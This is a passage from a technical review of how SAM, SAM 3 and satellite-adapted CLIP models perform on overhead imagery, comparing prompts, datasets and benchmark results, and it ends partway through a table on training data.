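*On the Effectiveness of Textual Prompting with Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (Blushtein-Livnon, Rafaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAM's top-ranked masks for solar panels, prompted with a centre point, were 30 points worse than those of the team's U-Net, even though the panels look simple from above. Size may be part of the reason. The residential installations in the study cover 8.3 m² on average. At 0.3 m per pixel, a square of that area is about 10 pixels wide, which is narrower than one 16-pixel cell of SAM's grid.

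Ren and colleagues enlarged the images before giving them to SAM. This often raised IoU, even though enlarging adds no detail, but the effect varied between datasets and sometimes lowered the score. They suspect SAM is biased towards the object sizes in its high-resolution training photographs.

De Carvalho and colleagues tested how object size affects SAM 2.1 by cutting scenes into smaller tiles. SAM 2 resizes every input to 1,024 pixels, so objects in a smaller tile appear larger. In the Brasília scene, a 4.5 m car is about 17 pixels long with 1,000-pixel tiles and 55 pixels long with 250-pixel tiles, allowing for the margin around each tile. With the smaller tiles, the share of all objects matched, with segments combined, rose from 56% to 85%.

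The same change lowered the share elsewhere, from 62% to 50% on an urban scene at 5 cm per pixel and from 96% to 75% on the farmland. A tile that shows only part of one field may come out as a single segment, and the software then joins such segments across tile edges until they cover several fields. Some of this loss therefore comes from the joining step, not from SAM 2.

De Carvalho and colleagues suggest tiles about 50 m wide. That fits their two urban scenes but not the farmland, where the best tiles were nearly 5 km wide. Tile size probably has to scale with the objects, so no single setting would suit both cars and fields. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) still lists object scale and resolution among the factors that affect SAM's transfer to overhead imagery, so this 2023 finding has held up.

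Resolution seems to matter less when SAM is given boxes. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues compared SAM 3's best results on aerial images at 0.13 m per pixel with those on satellite images at 0.30 m. With boxes, which SAM 3 treats as examples of what to find, IoU on the aerial images was 3.7 points higher for houses and 7.5 points lower for solar panels. With only the objects' names, it was 14.5 points higher for houses and 17.9 points higher for solar panels. The two sets of images came from different regions, so resolution may not explain all of these differences.

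### With a person choosing the masks

SAM is most useful on overhead images when a person can correct its outlines. Given one point per object and scored on its best candidate mask, it beat RITM, an older click-based method, by 50 points of IoU on solar panels and 45 on buildings, a larger lead than on photographs. After ten corrective clicks, the two methods were usually about equal. SAM had by then reached an IoU of at least 0.75 on six of ten tasks, though its scores were somewhat lower than on photographs. Correcting a mostly right outline is still often quicker than drawing a new one.

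*Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) measured how much time a version of SAM adapted to radar images of avalanches saves in outlining them. An expert outlined the avalanches in 25 images both by hand and with the tool, which cut the median time by 60%. The test involved only one person and one task, and seeing every image twice may have affected the times.

Some shapes are awkward to indicate with points or a box. *Breaking the Box* (2025) lets the user sketch a rough outline instead and reports more accurate masks than SAM's on objects with complex or unclear boundaries.

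Software is worse than people at placing prompts. *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model* (Jiang, Li and Cheng, 2025) cites a benchmark in which points placed by people outperformed six automatic strategies by 29% in complex domains. *Bridging Semantics and Geometry* (2025) calls SAM's dependence on good prompts a bottleneck for automated mapping.

### As an automatic mapper

In SAM's automatic mode, the software supplies a grid of points in place of a user's prompts, then uses SAM's own ranking to select among the candidate outlines. Meta used a grid this way to build SA-1B, and *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (2025) uses the automatic mode to outline farm fields.

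*Assessing SAM for Tree Crown Instance Segmentation from Drone Imagery* shows that SAM can make basic errors on drone images of trees, such as outlining only the background, missing the trees altogether or merging two crowns that touch. *Zero-Shot Tree Detection and Segmentation from Aerial Forest Imagery* (2025) found that SAM 2 without prompts tends to split aerial images into too many segments, which lowers precision. The study also used boxes from a trained tree detector to mark what SAM 2 should outline.

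Automatic mode also leaves much of a scene blank. At its default thresholds, SAM 2.1 covered 53% of the Brasília scene and matched 39% of the objects, again with segments combined. Looser thresholds cover more but admit worse masks. De Carvalho and colleagues handle this trade-off in several passes:

1. SAM 2.1 segments each tile from a grid of 64 by 64 points, and the software keeps only the masks with very high quality scores.
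2. The software paints the finished areas black, places points on the rest and runs SAM 2.1 again.
3. When a pass adds almost nothing, the software lowers the thresholds slightly.
4. At the end, it joins segments that meet across tile edges.

With 250-pixel tiles, this covered 98% of the scene and matched 85% of the objects, but took 18 hours on one graphics card to process less than 4 square kilometres. With loose thresholds, SAM 2's built-in option to repeat the process on enlarged crops matched 72% of the objects in under an hour. De Carvalho and colleagues measured a gain of only 6 points from that option, but they used the stricter default thresholds. For many users, the faster setting would be the better choice.

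Since SAM's masks carry no class, a person or another model still has to name each segment.

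## Why does SAM 3 miss things when given only their names?

SAM 3 accepts an object's name as a prompt, which should remove the separate step of identifying what each outline shows. Given only a name, it often finds little or nothing in overhead imagery, although it can outline the same objects once a user draws a box around one of them. Names also work less well than boxes on ordinary photographs, but they lose more of their accuracy than boxes do on overhead imagery.

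Dabaja and Celik compared the two kinds of prompt in July 2026 by asking SAM 3 for each class separately, using the bare class name, an exemplar box, or both. On DIOR they scored SAM 3's boxes. On iSAID they cut the 458 validation images into 9,512 patches and scored the outlines. The exemplar was a randomly chosen true object from the same image. They repeated the exemplar tests with seven different random choices, which barely changed the averages. The table gives mAP. For the filtered rows, they used the true labels to delete detections of classes that are absent from an image.

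| Prompt | DIOR | iSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 11.67 | 11.85 |
| Name, filtered | 13.11 | 12.70 |
| Exemplar box | 67.35 | 32.81 |
| Name and box | 65.08 | 35.35 |
| Name and box, filtered | 65.90 | 36.07 |

### How much does the box give away?

The 56-point difference on DIOR makes names look weaker than they are. An exemplar box shows SAM 3 what the object looks like in that image, at the right scale and in the same light. The boxed object also counts in the score, so SAM 3 gets credit for returning something the user has already found. The software can only draw an exemplar box where the class is present, so the box tests never include absent classes.

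Comparing the box with the filtered name removes the last of these advantages, but the difference on DIOR is still 54 points. The credit SAM 3 gets for the object already boxed probably matters much more. If an image shows one airport, the exemplar box is already the complete answer, but in a harbour with twenty ships, SAM 3 still has to find the other nineteen. The next table groups some of DIOR's classes by how many objects of that class an aerial image usually shows. The grouping is approximate, and the scores are averages of the class scores Dabaja and Celik report.

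| DIOR classes | Name, filtered | Exemplar box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually one per image (airport, dam, golf field, stadium, toll station, train station) | 10.5 | 87.2 | 76.7 |
| Usually several (airplane, ship, storage tank, tennis court, vehicle) | 32.9 | 55.8 | 22.9 |

For objects that come in groups, the gap between the box's score and the name's is only 5 points larger than the 18 points that Carion and colleagues measured on COCO, where the box has the same advantages. The loss is clearer in relative terms, since the name reaches 77% of the box's score on COCO, 59% on these five DIOR classes and 39% on iSAID. The name's score of 0 on airports is a real failure, although the box's score of 92 there is nearly meaningless as a measure of search.

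### Mostly misses, not false alarms

Dabaja and Celik conclude that SAM 3 scores badly from names mainly because it misses objects. The filter deletes every report of a class that isn't in the image, such as an airport where there is none, but this raised mAP by only 1.4 points on DIOR and 0.9 on iSAID. The filter doesn't remove false alarms in images that do contain the class, so these may account for some of the remaining errors.

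The scores of individual classes support this conclusion. Chimneys, train stations and windmills each have an AP of exactly 0.99% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with or without the filter. The COCO formula averages precision over 101 levels of recall, from 0% to 100%. If a detector finds fewer than 1% of the objects but its top-ranked box is correct, its precision is 1 at 0% recall and 0 at the other hundred levels, so its AP is 1/101, or 0.99%. SAM 3 therefore probably missed nearly all the objects in these three classes.

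Small size explains some of the misses. Given only names, SAM 3 scored 5.1 on DIOR's small objects and 18.8 on its large ones. But 18.8 is still very low, and size can't explain misses on airports, which are among the largest objects in the dataset. Small size also lowers scores with other kinds of prompt. On iSAID's small vehicles, SAM 3 scored 6.8 with the name and 8.0 with a box, so most of the difficulty there doesn't come from using a name.

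### Which names work?

SAM 3 does almost as well with some names as with an exemplar box, which marks an example of the object. On DIOR, it scored 60.2 with the name "airplane" and 66.5 with an exemplar box. It scored 44.7 with "stadium" and 38.3 with "tennis court", but 0 with "golf field" and 0.01 with "baseball field".

Dabaja and Celik also tested SAM 3 as a scene classifier on AID. For each image, they prompted it with each of the 30 scene names, multiplied the presence score by the score of the best-matching region, and chose the name with the highest product. The chosen name was correct for 38.7% of the images, far below the 69% that CLIP's ViT-L/14 reaches. The correct name was among the top five for 66.4%.

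The comparison with CLIP is somewhat unfair to SAM 3, because CLIP is trained to choose the best description of a whole picture, whereas SAM 3 detects whether one concept occurs somewhere in it. An aerial picture of a school may well include a car park, so a high score for "parking lot" can be correct and still produce the wrong label. A large share of the errors were scenes mislabelled as "parking lot" or "bare land". For pictures of schools and viaducts, the correct name was never among SAM 3's five highest-scoring labels.

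Several classes occur in both AID and DIOR, sometimes under slightly different names. Comparing their scores on the two datasets helps show where the names fail as prompts.

| Class (AID / DIOR) | AID, correct | AID, in top five | DIOR, name | DIOR, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 90.7% | 99.3% | 44.7 | 92.1 |
| Baseball field | 79.6% | 98.6% | 0.01 | 78.3 |
| Storage tank | 76.4% | 95.3% | 25.1 | 49.2 |
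| Bridge | 66.1% | 91.1% | 1.3 | 39.0 |
| Airport | 21.4% | 80.6% | 0 | 92.4 |
| Railway station / train station | 0.8% | 16.2% | 0.6 | 84.3 |
| Viaduct / overpass | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 50.8 |

Dabaja and Celik suggest that SAM 3 learned its words mostly from ground-level views. A church seen from the street has a steeple and a façade, but from above it looks like a few rectangles, so the word "church" may not match the satellite image. They say they didn't examine the model's internal features, so this remains a hypothesis.

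This explanation fits stations and viaducts, which fail in both tests, better than it fits baseball fields and bridges. In AID scenes of baseball fields and bridges, SAM 3 usually ranks the correct name above 29 others, so it evidently connects these names with overhead views, yet it finds hardly any of either on DIOR. Differences between the tests could account for this. An AID scene is chosen to show its subject, and only the order of the names matters. DIOR's objects can be a small part of the image, and a detection has to cover nearly the same area as the labelled box. Given the name "baseball field", SAM 3 may outline a different part of the ground from the one that DIOR's annotators boxed. That would be consistent with the 15-point drop in the baseball-field score when the name was added to a correct exemplar box, but nobody has compared the outlines directly.

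### Can a better phrase help?

Dabaja and Celik used only the datasets' own class names as prompts. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues tried ten phrases for each of four targets and kept the one that worked best on 50 labelled images. Phrases that describe how something looks from above generally worked better than abstract phrases, such as "tree mortality", or phrases that suit a view from the ground, such as "standing dead tree". The table gives IoU without further training. The boxes come from the true masks.

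| Target | Best phrase | Phrase | Boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | "rectangular structure" | 69.9 | 67.2 | 70.1 |
| Solar panels | "tilted solar panels" | 55.6 | 17.1 | 67.5 |
| Sinkholes | "dark circular void in soil" | 8.9 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Dead trees | "silvery dead crown aerial view" | 0 | 37.1 | 67.8 |

Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues write that text alone consistently does worst, which is true of the averages but not of every class. Without further training, the phrase did slightly better than boxes on houses and much better on solar panels. SAM 3 found no dead trees from the phrase alone, yet adding the phrase to the boxes raised IoU by 31 points. A phrase can therefore give SAM 3 useful information even when the model can't find anything with it alone.

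Adding a name to a box doesn't always help. On DIOR it lowered mAP by 1.5 points when only classes that were present were compared, and on iSAID it raised mAP by 3.3 points. Dabaja and Celik resampled the test images 1,000 times and found that neither change was due to which images were in the test set. Baseball fields, vehicles and ships account for most of the loss on DIOR, and the other 17 classes lost an average of 0.2 points. On iSAID, 12 of 15 classes improved, and football fields gained the most, at 17.5 points.

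The same name can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. The name "harbor" raised the score by 5.6 points on DIOR but lowered it by 0.9 on iSAID. The datasets differ both in their labels and in whether the test scores boxes or outlines, and Dabaja and Celik didn't separate the effects of these differences. Carion and colleagues also got mixed results outside overhead imagery, where adding the name raised the score by 1.3 points on COCO but lowered it by 0.4 on ODinW13, a collection of 13 varied detection datasets.

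### Do other detectors do better?

Other models that find objects by name do even worse on these datasets. Dabaja and Celik tested four families of open-vocabulary detectors, which accept any class name. For iSAID, they used the original SAM to turn the detectors' boxes into outlines. The table shows the best version from each family.

| Model | DIOR | iSAID |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 11.67 | 11.85 |
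| OWLv2 | 9.40 | 7.20 |
| Grounding DINO | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| YOLOE | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| YOLO-World | 1.18 | 0.67 |

SAM 3 and OWLv2 score about a fifth of what Carion and colleagues report for them on COCO. Grounding DINO's small version drops from 45.7 to 1.3, only 3% of its COCO score. Part of that drop may be because Dabaja and Celik discarded its less confident boxes to avoid a large number of wrong labels. Discarding those boxes cuts off the lower part of the ranking.

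Losses of this size also occur outside overhead imagery. On RF100-VL, which combines 100 specialised datasets, SAM 3 scored 15.2 when given only names, and the small version of Grounding DINO scored 15.7.

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on 3,592 overhead images with 80 classes, some of them from DIOR. OWLv2 did best, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 27.6%. It found a quarter of the objects and produced more than two false alarms for each correct detection.

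In the same study, Grounding DINO's F1 score was 0.5% when one prompt listed all 80 class names, and 7.4% when Tsourveloudis named only the classes in the image, one at a time. He concludes that confusion between names is the main bottleneck. But Grounding DINO still missed 96% of the objects when prompted one name at a time, so most of the problem remained without that confusion. SAM 3 always takes one name at a time, which probably explains why it gains so little from knowing which classes are present.

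Starting each prompt with "Aerial view of" raised Grounding DINO's precision from 70% to 93%, but the model found even fewer objects. Adding synonyms didn't help either.

### Drawing class maps without training

SAM 3 does much better at producing a class map of the ground than at finding separate objects. A class map assigns every pixel one of the dataset's classes, and the usual score is mIoU. The methods below keep SAM 3's weights frozen and change only how they prompt it and combine its outputs.

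Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SegEarth-OV3*, use two of SAM 3's outputs. One consists of masks for separate objects, and the other is a map that scores every pixel for the prompted concept. Their method has four steps:

1. It prompts SAM 3 with each class name, sometimes adding synonyms.
2. It merges the object masks into one map, and takes the higher of that map and the pixel map at each point.
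3. It multiplies the result by the presence score, which suppresses classes that seem to be absent.
4. It gives each pixel the class with the highest score, or "background" if all the scores are low.

With $s_c$ for the presence score of class $c$, $S_c(x)$ for the pixel map at point $x$, and $M_{ck}(x)$ and $q_{ck}$ for object mask $k$ and its confidence, the score of class $c$ at that point is

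$$P_c(x) = s_c\,\max\Big(S_c(x),\ \max_k\, q_{ck}\,M_{ck}(x)\Big)$$

The object masks and the pixel map complement each other. On LoveDA, a land-cover dataset, the object masks alone scored 32.2, the pixel map alone 35.4, and the combination 47.4. For buildings, the object masks did much better than the pixel map (61.4 against 44.9), and the combination reached 64.3. The combination also did better than either output alone for roads.

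SegEarth-OV3 averaged 53.4 mIoU over eight overhead datasets in tests by its developers, Li and colleagues, and 52.2 in a later reproduction. Methods that build class maps from CLIP's patch embeddings averaged 32 to 41, while SegFormer-b0, a small network trained on each dataset's labels, averaged 58.2. Li and colleagues adjusted two confidence thresholds for each dataset to get roughly the best results, so SegEarth-OV3 does involve some tuning.

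### Improving the words

The reproduction comes from *Prompt-Calibrated SAM 3 for Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ProC-SAM3. The method uses a language model to write several phrases for each class, filters them, and keeps the strongest response at each pixel. It raised the average to 56.1.

The filtering was essential. On three of the datasets, plain class names averaged 51.4 mIoU, but when the language model wrote phrases without restrictions, the average fell to 44.1. For "road", it suggested words such as "path" and "avenue", which can match the wrong parts of a scene. Letting the language model see images raised the average to 54.0. Adding rules about what each class should look like raised it to 56.1 and reduced the list for "road" to phrases such as "asphalt road" and "paved road".

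*ROSE-SAM3* selects phrases based on SAM 3's outputs on unlabelled images from the target dataset. It keeps the original class name and adds at most two phrases. Each added phrase must cover new areas without overriding areas that SAM 3 consistently assigns to another class, and must do so on at least four of five groups of images. This method averages 57.3 over the eight datasets, the best result so far without training. On four of them, choosing phrases this way raised mIoU by 2.6 points, and a more elaborate way of combining the outputs added only 0.2.

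A third approach uses labels. Pei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming SAM3 in the Wild*, build a "concept bank" from each dataset's training masks. They average the image features of each class, pick the most typical examples, and measure how well candidate phrases make SAM 3 outline them. They then replace the class name with a weighted average of the best phrases' embeddings. On four overhead datasets, this raised mIoU from 39.1 for plain SAM 3 to 52.1. The method updates no weights, but it isn't zero-shot in the usual sense, because it needs labelled images from the target dataset. ROSE-SAM3 averages 52.0 on the same four datasets without labels.

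All these gains come with frozen image features, so SAM 3 must already represent much of what it needs to separate the classes. That agrees with the finding for CLIP, where the match with text caused most of the errors. But class names are often poor prompts even when the pictures are familiar, so viewpoint isn't the only problem. The concept bank also raised mIoU on eight datasets of ordinary photographs from 57.5 to 67.1, a gain only moderately smaller than the 13 points on overhead images.

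### Why do class maps look so much better than detection?

Much of the contrast between an mIoU above 50 and an mAP below 12 comes from the task. iSAID shows this most directly because both tests use it. Given only class names, SAM 3 scores 11.85 mAP on iSAID, while SegEarth-OV3 scores 27.6 mIoU.

The score of a class map pools the pixels of each class, so merging neighbouring objects doesn't lower it, as with the pooled scores for SAM. Missing a hundred small boats lowers it only slightly if the large ships are correct, whereas a detection score counts each boat as much as each ship.

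Low scores also do less harm in a class map than in a detection ranking. Suppose a pixel on a road scores 0.10 for "road", 0.03 for "building" and 0.02 for "tree". The map labels it correctly if 0.10 is above the cut-off for background. In a detection ranking, an object with a score of 0.10 could rank below many false alarms from other images and add almost nothing to AP.

The classes also differ. Most of the eight map datasets label broad things with everyday names, such as buildings, roads, trees and water, rather than toll stations or ground track fields. iSAID, which labels particular kinds of object, has the lowest score of the eight for all three methods. It is also hard for trained networks, since SegFormer-b0 reached only 36.2 there, about one point more than ROSE-SAM3.

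Three of the eight datasets, UDD5, VDD and UAVid, consist of drone images and raise the average considerably. This table separates them from the other five and includes CorrCLIP, one of the strongest CLIP-based methods, for comparison.

| Method | Three drone datasets | Other five datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrCLIP | 43.9 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| SegEarth-OV3, reproduced | 63.6 | 45.3 | 52.2 |
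| ProC-SAM3 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| ROSE-SAM3 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

Drones fly low and often point their cameras at a slant, so their pictures probably look more like the photographs SAM 3 learned from. SegEarth-OV3 leads CorrCLIP by 20 points on the drone datasets but by only 6.5 on the others. On GID, which has coarser satellite images and classes such as forest and farmland, its lead is only 1.3 points (42.2 against 40.9). An earlier CLIP-based method from some of the same researchers beat both with 46.3.

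## Does training CLIP on satellite images close the gap?

Further training on satellite images closes only a small part of the gap. In the broadest comparison, the best satellite-adapted CLIP averages 71.3% over 12 datasets, against 66.4% for the original CLIP with the same ViT-L/14 encoder. The adapted model makes about one-seventh fewer errors. Another adapted model, RemoteCLIP, is no better than the original on average and much worse on coarse images.

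The usual method is to continue training CLIP from its released weights, with the same network and contrastive loss, on overhead images instead of web photographs. Suitable text is hard to find because most satellite images have no captions. *RemoteCLIP* first tried three hand-captioned collections with about 13,700 images in total. This worked for small versions of CLIP, but ViT-L/14 severely overfitted.

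### Getting captions for images that have none

RemoteCLIP then turned existing labels into captions. It used ten datasets with boxes around objects and four with a class for every pixel, where it drew a box around each connected region. It then used simple rules to generate five captions per image. One describes the objects in the centre, one describes those elsewhere, and three give the number of some randomly chosen objects, using words such as "many" for counts above ten. With the hand-captioned collections included, the dataset has 165,745 images and 828,725 captions. About a third of the images come from drones.

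These rule-made captions can mention only the classes that someone had labelled, and they helped only when combined with human-written captions. The original CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder averaged 50.6% over the team's 12 test datasets. Its average fell to 24.1% after training only on the images with rule-made captions and to 48.8% after training only on the hand-captioned images, but rose to 53.5% after training on both.

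Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*, assembled about 5 million pairs from two sources. They searched 11 public web collections for captions with words related to remote sensing, removed duplicates, and used two models to discard pictures that didn't look like overhead images. This left 3.0 million pairs, mostly aerial views. The other 2.1 million images come from three satellite datasets that had class labels but no captions, and a captioning model, BLIP-2, described them in four steps:

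1. BLIP-2 writes 20 candidate captions for an image.
2. Two CLIP models rank the candidates and keep the best five.
3. The software rotates the image to 12 angles and picks the caption whose similarity to the image varies least.
4. It adds a sentence built from the image's metadata, such as its location and class label.

Zhang and colleagues found that choosing captions by rotation removes invented details but favours general descriptions. They trained GeoRSCLIP, a CLIP model, on images paired with these captions.

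SkyScript takes its text from OpenStreetMap. Wang and colleagues sampled 400,000 small areas around the world, then searched the map for rare features that the sample had missed. Each mapped object has tags, such as "surface: asphalt", and rules join these into captions like "landuse of vineyard, surrounded by road of service". The captions are stilted, but they cover 29,000 tags, whereas earlier satellite datasets had at most 150 classes. In a manual check of 1,000 image–tag pairs, 96.1% of the tags were correct.

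SkyScript started with 5.2 million pairs of images and captions, and Wang and colleagues used the original CLIP to keep the half that matched best. They trained SkyCLIP on this half, and it averaged 59.9% on seven datasets, compared with 58.7% for a model trained on all the pairs and 59.8% for one trained on the best fifth. Filtering with CLIP discards correct pairs that CLIP doesn't yet recognise, and those might be the most useful for training. For models trained on the best 30% of pairs, filtering instead with a CLIP model already trained on overhead images raised the average from 59.9% to 60.7%.

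*LHRS-Bot* (2024), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises RS5M for lacking orthorectified satellite images (images corrected to match the geometry of a map) and SkyScript for having captions with too little visual detail. The first criticism seems to apply mainly to RS5M's web images, since its other 2.1 million images come from satellite datasets.

Some methods need few captions. *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (Weng, Pang and Xia, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of S-CLIP, which trains on a few captioned images and many uncaptioned ones. For each uncaptioned image, it uses a mixture of the captions of similar images in place of the missing caption.

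### Using photographs from the ground as a bridge

In *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2023) trained a satellite model, GRAFT, without any text. They collected outdoor Flickr photographs with accurate coordinates and paired each satellite image with up to 25 photographs taken inside the area it covers. CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, turns the photographs into embeddings. A second image encoder, which starts as a copy of CLIP's, learns to give each satellite image an embedding similar to those of its photographs.

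Write $s_i$ for the embedding of satellite image $i$, and $g_{ij}$ for the embedding of photograph $j$ out of the $n_i$ taken there. For a batch of $N$ satellite images, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\frac{e^{s_i\cdot g_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{a}\sum_{b} e^{s_i\cdot g_{ab}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls the sharpness of the softmax, and the sums in the denominator run over all the photographs in the batch. The loss falls when a satellite image's embedding is close to those of all its own photographs and far from the rest. CLIP's text encoder already matches the photographs, so it should also match the satellite images. A satellite picture of a lake ends up near the photographs people took on its shore, and therefore near the word "lake".

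The team trained separate models for aerial images at 1 m per pixel and Sentinel-2 images at 10 m, each on about 2 million images. Accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 53.6% to 63.8% with a ViT-B/16 encoder but barely changed with the coarser ViT-B/32 (47.6% to 47.8%). The gain was much larger on SAT-6, a set of aerial images only 28 pixels wide, where ViT-B/32 went from 30.4% to 72.4%.

Mall and colleagues also tried training on the web text attached to the photographs instead of the photographs' embeddings. This lowered mAP on their validation images from 74.8 to 65.4, probably because such text is often irrelevant to the picture. GRAFT's main weakness is moving objects. The satellite rarely passes over at the moment someone photographs a cargo ship, so a search for ships tends to return places where ships might be.

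### The adapted models on equal terms

Baltzi and colleagues tested four satellite-adapted versions of ViT-L/14 on the same images, and with the same class names and templates, as the original. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. LAION-RS is the collection of overhead images that Wang and colleagues extracted from the web. The comparison did not include GRAFT.

| Dataset | CLIP | RemoteCLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-RS | SkyCLIP | GeoRSCLIP |
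|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHU-RS19 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| Optimal-31 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| PatternNet | 75.9 | 64.1 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| RESISC45 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| AID | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 76.9 |
| RSC11 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| MLRSNet | 65.6 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| SIRI-WHU | 65.2 | 67.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
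| RSSCN7 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| EuroSAT | 63.3 | 42.9 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 64.3 |
| RSICB256 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| RSICB128 | 40.2 | 33.9 | 42.3 | 48.5 | 41.4 |
| **Average** | **66.4** | **64.9** | **68.9** | **70.7** | **71.3** |

SkyCLIP and the LAION-RS model beat CLIP on all 12 datasets, and GeoRSCLIP beats it on 11, but the gains are usually small. On EuroSAT, even SkyCLIP is nearly 30 points below a linear probe on the largest original CLIP. RSICB128, which has difficult class names, remains hard for every model.

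Better general training can achieve some of the same improvement. MetaCLIP-2.5B, which had no special satellite training, averages 68.6%, which closes nearly half of the difference between CLIP and GeoRSCLIP. When Baltzi and colleagues also centre the image embeddings, MetaCLIP-2.5B reaches 71.1% with the overhead templates, while GeoRSCLIP stays at 71.3%. GeoRSCLIP keeps a clearer lead with LLaMA's class descriptions, at 74.1% against 71.3% for MetaCLIP-2.5B.

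Satellite training helps more when the user searches for images by class name. With the overhead templates, retrieval mAP is 59.2 for CLIP, 69.8 for GeoRSCLIP and 70.7 for SkyCLIP. Centring the text embeddings, which needs no training, raises CLIP to 68.4 and SkyCLIP to 72.9, shrinking SkyCLIP's lead from 11.5 points to 4.5. RemoteCLIP gains the most from centring, rising from 54.5 to 70.3 and overtaking CLIP. This suggests that a shared offset was hiding useful information in its embeddings.

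### Why does RemoteCLIP look better in its own paper?

The RemoteCLIP paper reported an average gain of 5.6 points for ViT-L/14 on the same test datasets. The two studies mostly agree about the original CLIP but not about RemoteCLIP.

| Dataset | CLIP, *RemoteCLIP* | RemoteCLIP, *RemoteCLIP* | CLIP, Baltzi and colleagues | RemoteCLIP, Baltzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID | 69.9 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 84.2 |
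| Optimal-31 | 76.8 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
| RESISC45 | 69.2 | 79.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| RSC11 | 67.1 | 74.9 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| PatternNet | 73.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| EuroSAT | 60.2 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| **Average of all 12** | **65.7** | **71.3** | **66.4** | **64.9** |

Templates don't explain the disagreement, because Baltzi and colleagues still measured only 64.4% for RemoteCLIP, against 64.1% for CLIP, when they used a single template much like the RemoteCLIP team's. The two studies disagree only on the largest model, ViT-L/14. Their averages for RemoteCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 versions are within about a point of each other. The ViT-L/14 weights that other researchers downloaded may not be the ones used for the published table, but neither study shows whether this is the case.

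A separate test by Wang and colleagues supports the lower scores. RemoteCLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 50.0% across seven datasets, almost 4 points below the original CLIP. On EuroSAT, RemoteCLIP scored 27.8%, compared with 41.9% for CLIP.

The RemoteCLIP paper reports losses on EuroSAT with the smaller models, 11 points for ViT-B/32 and 25 for ResNet-50. It suggests that resolution may be the cause, because the models were trained on detailed images and EuroSAT's tiles are only 64 pixels wide. This is plausible, since most of the training images come from datasets with boxes around objects such as vehicles and ships, many of which are too small to see at EuroSAT's 10 m per pixel. The other three collections contain more coarse images. RS5M includes 344,385 training images from BigEarthNet, a Sentinel-2 dataset; SkyScript draws on Sentinel-2 and Landsat; and LAION-RS contains images that people posted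 online at varying resolutions.

Small training batches may also have held back the ViT-L/14 version. The team used batches of 256 pairs for the smaller models but only 28 for this one, so each image was compared with just 27 wrong captions, versus 32,767 in the original CLIP. Having fewer wrong captions would make training less effective, but it can't explain why two studies get different scores for the same model.

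### Did the training images include the test images?

RemoteCLIP stands out most on AID. In the comparison by Baltzi and colleagues, its ViT-B/32 version scores 91.5%, while no other team's model exceeds 78.9%. Among the ViT-L/14 models, RemoteCLIP gains 15 points on AID, GeoRSCLIP gains 7.5, and the other two gain about 3. Such a large lead on one dataset raises the suspicion that RemoteCLIP's training data included some AID images.

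RemoteCLIP looked for duplicates by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that summarises how an image looks, and removed images whose codes differed in at most one bit. This eliminated between 40 and about 3,000 images per dataset, but the paper doesn't report how many matched AID. Such a strict rule could also miss another crop of the same scene or a picture of the same place from a different date, so the true overlap with AID is unknown.

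Wang and colleagues trained CLIP on four hand-captioned collections, two of which RemoteCLIP also used. Their ViT-B/32 version scored 71.1% on AID, only 1.5 points above the original CLIP, while RemoteCLIP's scored 87.1% in the same test. The two shared collections don't seem to be enough to explain RemoteCLIP's higher score, although differences in training could matter too. RemoteCLIP may have scored higher because its other training images resemble AID's scenes.

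The effect of familiar data is easier to see in retrieval, where each adapted model ranked first on the collection it had trained on. RemoteCLIP trained partly on RSICD, a captioned collection, and its mean recall there when matching images to captions was 36.3, against 23.7 for SkyCLIP and 19.7 for CLIP. On a test set from SkyScript, the collection used to train SkyCLIP, SkyCLIP scored 8.5, RemoteCLIP 5.1 and CLIP 3.0.

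The other models' training data may also overlap with their test data. RS5M's captions can include the class labels of images in fMoW's training set, so a test of GeoRSCLIP on fMoW wouldn't be zero-shot in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues argue that SkyScript is unlikely to share images with their test datasets, because those usually come from commercial satellites. The exception is EuroSAT, which comes from Sentinel-2, one of SkyScript's sources. The web images in LAION-RS could also include copies of published datasets. The gains on EuroSAT are therefore less certain evidence of transfer than they seem, though none of this shows that the scores are inflated.

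### How much comes from overhead images already on the web?

In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only the training data. They started each run from the same CLIP weights and measured average accuracy on seven datasets outside SkyScript. RemoteCLIP is left out because another team trained it.

| Further training | Image–text pairs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
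| None | – | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| Hand-written captions | not stated | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| LAION-RS | 726,000 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
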